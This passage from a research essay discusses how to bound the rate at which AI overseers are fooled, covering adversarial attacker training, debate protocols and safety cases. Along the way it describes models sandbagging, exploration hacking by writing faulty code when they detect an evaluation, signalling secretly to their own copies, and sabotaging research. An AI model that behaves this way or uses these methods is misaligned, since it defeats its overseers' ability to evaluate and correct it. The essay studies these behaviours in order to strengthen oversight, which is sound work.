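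Here p is one attacker's average success rate on questions like those in the sample, not the success rate of its best argument. If the earlier model writes a deceptive argument once in 10,000 attempts, and that argument always works while the others never do, the researcher will see no successes in 300 trials 97% of the time. After the idealized training described earlier, the same model would write that argument 69% of the time. An upper limit of 1% on p before training is therefore consistent with a fooling rate of 69% afterward.

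To put an upper limit on how often a search succeeds, a researcher has to count each complete search as one trial. If she draws 100 arguments for each of 300 questions, shows a fresh grader the best one for each question and sees no successes, she can say that this search fools such graders less than 1% of the time. That takes 30,000 arguments, and the limit doesn't apply to a best-of-1,000 search or to another model.

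The trials must also be independent. Suppose 30 people give ten verdicts each and nobody is fooled. If one person in ten in the wider population accepts every wrong answer, a group of 30 will include none of them about 4% of the time. So even with 300 verdicts, the study can't rule out a fooling rate just under 10%. Reusing 30 questions ten times each causes the same problem.

### When training fails to produce a successful attacker

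Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2023 that a failed attack is useful evidence if the attacker is the model that the overseers will actually have to supervise. They proposed training that model to do as badly as possible according to information hidden from the overseers, while still earning about as much approval as a normally trained model. One possible reward is

$$\lambda R_{\text{overseer}} - (1-\lambda) R_{\text{expert}},$$

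where the expert has the hidden information. At λ = 1 the model seeks only approval, and lower values put more pressure on it to be wrong. *Evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward*, the Codenames experiment described earlier, is a small version of this idea with simulated overseers.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt conclude that the oversight is adequate for a particular model in a particular setting if training can't produce a version of that model that is both bad and approved. In an ordinary test, a model could behave well because it suspects that the researchers know the answers. Their test removes this option by rewarding the model for being wrong.

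The argument has two main conditions. First, researchers need observable failures that are about as hard to get past the overseers as the failures they fear. For example, to test whether mathematicians could supervise a model in a new field, they could have mathematicians from other areas judge its advice on number theory and have number theorists provide the correct answers. Second, training must bring out the model's full ability. Shlegeris and Greenblatt would also repeat the test for each model and each use, rather than rely on extrapolating from weak models to strong ones.

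One proposed variation handles questions with no known answer. Researchers train two copies of the model to win approval while contradicting each other. If graders accept each copy's answer 70% of the time, at least one wrong answer fools them 70% of the time, even if nobody knows which answer is wrong. Failure to produce such a pair is weaker evidence about the graders' accuracy, because they might consistently favour the same wrong answer.

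#### Could the model hold back?

A model with goals of its own might argue badly during the test so that researchers don't find and fix the overseers' weaknesses. In reinforcement learning, it could do this by exploration hacking, which here means never trying its most persuasive arguments so that training can't reinforce them.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt take the objection seriously but doubt that it defeats their approach. They would mix reinforcement learning with imitation of skilled people, so that the model could safely hold back only when it was very confident which kind of training it was in. They also expect models to become useful and dangerous before they can resist training well enough to cause unfixable problems. They present these replies as intuitions and concede an exception for very rare rewards. If a model would reveal a secret signal only to other copies of itself, the signal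 might never appear during training, so training couldn't reinforce it.

In 2023, exploration hacking was only a theoretical possibility. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to do it. One model learned to write subtly faulty programs whenever a prompt contained a sign of a safety evaluation. It passed about 65% of tests when the sign was absent and about 20% when it was present, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct programs didn't close the gap. But a version trained less to hold back recovered much of its performance.

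How a model holds back also affects whether training can overcome it. On four-option biology questions, a model trained to choose wrong answers improved from 25% to more than 50% under reinforcement learning, but one trained to pick the shortest answer didn't improve at all. The training method compares several responses to the same prompt, so it can't improve the model if they are all identical. A search could fail for the same reason if the attacker always wrote the same kind of weak argument.

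Supervised training on good examples was much more effective. Training on correct programs written by a smaller model restored the hidden coding ability in about 100 steps. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every model that had been holding back. Detecting those models was harder. The auditors classified only one model in five correctly at first, and two in five once they could train the models.

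Training sometimes also improved models that hadn't been holding back, which made it an unreliable way to detect the ones that had. That wouldn't matter to someone testing a grader, who needs the strongest attacker available, regardless of why it improved.

These results support the imitation part of Shlegeris and Greenblatt's reply. But researchers had trained these models to hold back, and a model that did so for its own reasons might be harder to correct. Jang and colleagues also found that current frontier models can reason about suppressing their exploration when they know enough about their training, but this is still far short of successfully resisting training.

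#### Could training miss the best strategy?

A cooperative attacker might also fail to find the strongest argument. Researchers can demonstrate a correct program to a model, but not an argument more persuasive than any they have seen. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that training a model to imitate people may teach it human strategies when its own would work better. For instance, AI agents on one set of research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts.

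Human overseers can suggest strategies for the model to try, and Redwood Research thinks this may prevent the worst cases of exploration hacking. Suggestions would also help an honest attacker that had settled on one style, but they are limited to strategies the overseers have thought of.

Researchers could also test their training method by teaching a model a persuasive trick, training it to hide the trick, and checking whether their usual training brings it back. Redwood Research describes tests of this kind and notes that they can only confirm the recovery of abilities that researchers have already seen. If the same training recovers a variety of planted tricks, a run that fails to fool the grader is good evidence that the grader resists this model. Without such a check, the failure may only show that the training was poor.

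### Proofs that cover every arguer

A proof can rule out arguments that no search has tried. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, repeat an example from the original work on debate. A logical formula is satisfiable if some way of setting its variables to true or false makes the formula true. Suppose a grader accepts "this formula is satisfiable" only after checking such a setting supplied by the arguer. No arguer can convince that grader that an unsatisfiable formula is satisfiable.

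Debate extends this to questions that have no short certificate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) restates the original result that a judge with limited computing power can decide any problem in PSPACE with the help of two debaters who have unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the set of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an enormous amount of time. In the proof, the honest side has a winning strategy against every possible opponent.

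Real debaters have limited computing power, so an obfuscated argument can contain a flaw that neither debater can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to solve this by having one debater break a claim into sub-claims and the other estimate how likely each is to be true. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee, which holds for each question instead of on average.

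In their example, Alice defends a claim that is true if most of the correct papers in a field support it. She says two-thirds of the papers do. If the claim is actually false, no more than half of the papers can support it, so she must have misrepresented at least one-sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from the two-thirds she listed, and has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking one she misrepresented. Alice then has to defend that paper, and she can break her defence into further sub-claims. After a fixed number of steps, a human judges the final sub-claim.

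If Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of success at each step, he has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a dishonest Alice in a three-step run. Over 300 independent runs, his chance of catching her rises to at least 99%, whatever strategy she uses. With 99 sub-claims at each step, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 final sub-claims.

#### What the proof assumes about the judge

Li and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle, which always answers the final question correctly. If judges instead rejected 1% of true final sub-claims, an honest Alice would have a 95% chance of at least one wrong rejection in 300 runs, so a single rejection would no longer prove dishonesty. Systematic mistakes are worse, because more runs won't help Bob if Alice can steer every lie towards final sub-claims that people always get wrong.

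Lechner and colleagues show that judging errors can also multiply during training. In their model, the debaters learn the right answers from verdicts, and an error in a verdict can take any form. For every constant d greater than 1, they construct problems where a learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least some constant times dk mistakes when k rounds are misjudged. With ordinary labels, k wrong labels cause roughly k mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly. The result shows that training can be this fragile, but it applies to specially constructed problems and may not be typical.

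#### Where the measurements fit in

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true for debate to make an AI system safe. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one is for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work. The case has three key assumptions: the debaters don't hold back during training, obfuscated arguments don't win, and human input rewards correct answers reliably enough.

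Supporting the third assumption requires the measurements described here. Buhl and colleagues need to show that the human judgments used in training have bounded systematic error. They expect random errors to cancel out during training, but not errors that come from biases or emotional appeals, which a debater could learn to exploit. They propose trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare people's verdicts with the truth. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other fields, and that nobody knows how much systematic error is acceptable.

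A persuasive-argument search would test this assumption more severely than ordinary trial debates. Researchers would take false final sub-claims, search for the most convincing argument for each, and show those arguments to graders who weren't involved in the search. If the safety case can tolerate a 5% error rate and the search finds a 40% error rate on the sub-claims that debaters are likely to reach, the assumption fails. If the search finds 2%, the assumption is better supported but still unproven, because 2% is only a lower bound on the worst-case error rate. The search may have missed arguments that would mislead graders more often.

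Buhl and colleagues also need a model that simulates the human judges, since people can't judge every debate during training. That requires a separate claim that the simulation stays close to real people, which is the transfer problem again. They don't think their sketch can yet support a strong argument that a system is safe.

### Allowing fewer kinds of argument

Researchers can also get a guarantee by shrinking the set of possible arguments until they can check all of it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{1200}$ sequences of 300 words, most of them nonsense. But if an argument can only consist of up to three sentences quoted from a 300-sentence story, there are 4,500,250 possible arguments, ignoring sentence order, and a researcher could run a language-model grader on every one. If the grader always gives the same verdict on the same text, the results give its exact worst-case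 accuracy on that question for that format.

Even a much smaller set of arguments is hard to test with human graders. If an argument can only be a single quoted sentence, there are 300 arguments to test. Suppose 100 people judge each one and nobody is fooled. Allowing for the 300 separate tests, the researcher can be 95% confident that every sentence fools fewer than about 8% of such people. This limits how persuasive the best argument in the format can be, but it takes 30,000 verdicts for one question, and 30,000 people if nobody sees the question twice.

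Researchers can also ban or penalize the most troublesome arguments. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block types of claim that people are likely to get systematically wrong. Li and colleagues penalize arguments that depend too heavily on small details. For example, if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her claim, her opponent Bob can win by pointing out that one misjudged paper could reverse the conclusion.

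Such rules can also exclude good arguments. The claim about the 50 papers may be true, and an answer that depends on the mood of a story may need more explanation than three quotations provide. Buhl and colleagues worry that some truths are known only through experience with many examples, including much of what makes a research plan promising. A grader who rejects every answer that lacks a permitted argument will reject some correct ones, so researchers need to measure how often that happens as well as the fooling rate.

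Restrictions don't remove every misleading argument. True quotations can still be selective. Buhl and colleagues also point out that a debater might use a term in different senses in different sub-claims, and a judge who sees only one final sub-claim wouldn't notice. Any guarantee also applies only while the restriction is in force, so it no longer covers what the grader reads if the deployed system can add a paragraph of its own.

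### Whether all possible texts are the right target

One might reply that nobody needs a guarantee against all possible texts, and that it is more useful to know how well the grader does against the systems they will actually face. Some possible message quotes the grader's private diary and plays perfectly on their fears, but on this view it doesn't matter if no system could find it.

Several sources take this approach. Shlegeris and Greenblatt ask only whether oversight is adequate for a particular model. Redwood Research recommends testing with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in at least as dangerous as the person or model it replaces. For example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors may be a reasonable stand-in for the few people likely to misuse a model on their own, but not for the whole research community.

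The danger is drawing the class of arguments too narrowly. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit its overseer if it gains by doing so, as when it is trained on the overseer's verdicts, and that its ability and computing resources also matter. If the class includes a model's ordinary arguments but not those it would learn from thousands of training steps against the grader, it leaves out a foreseeable threat.

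Shlegeris and Greenblatt disagree with that paper about how much the weaknesses of automated overseers matter. They accept that a reward model will have exploitable flaws, but expect continued training on new human verdicts to stop the attacker from exploiting them too far. They want to test the whole oversight process, including the people. If they are right, a reward model that fails under attack isn't a disaster by itself, but how often the people who correct it are fooled matters more.

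The class also goes out of date, so a fooling rate measured against last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's. Redwood Research limits its analysis to deployments where the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and advises repeating the tests as methods improve. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the related criticism that AI safety cases often justify a system after development, whereas safety-critical industries use them to manage risks throughout a system's life.

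For most decisions, it is still better to estimate the grader's worst-case accuracy against a stated class of attackers than its minimum accuracy over all possible texts. That minimum is impossible to measure for free-form arguments, and it doesn't depend on how strong the model facing the grader is. The class should include the model in use, the training it will receive, and a margin for improvements before the next test. The minimum over all texts matters more when a single failure would be catastrophic or when one successful text could be reused many times. In those cases, it is safer to use answers that the grader can verify regardless of how they are argued.

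### Wording for each kind of evidence

The figures below come from the examples above, except for the training run, which is invented.

| Evidence | Wording that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Selected arguments fooled 40% of fresh graders, with a standard error of 2.6 points | "With 95% confidence, the best available arguments fool graders like these at least 36% of the time. Worst-case accuracy on wrong answers is at most 64%." |
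| A best-of-100 search fooled none of 300 graders, each on a different question | "With 95% confidence, this search with this attacker fools such graders less than 1% of the time on questions like these. Other attackers and larger searches could do better." |
| Training failed to produce a successful attacker | "This model didn't learn to fool the graders in 5,000 training steps. The same training recovered nine of ten planted tricks. The model may have held back, or a better strategy may exist." |
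| A proof about a debate protocol | "If judges are right about the final sub-claims and the argument doesn't depend on small details, a dishonest debater will almost certainly lose, whatever it argues." |
| A language-model grader rejected all 4,500,250 permitted arguments for a wrong answer | "No permitted set of quotations makes this version of the grader accept this answer. The result doesn't cover free text, other questions or human graders." |
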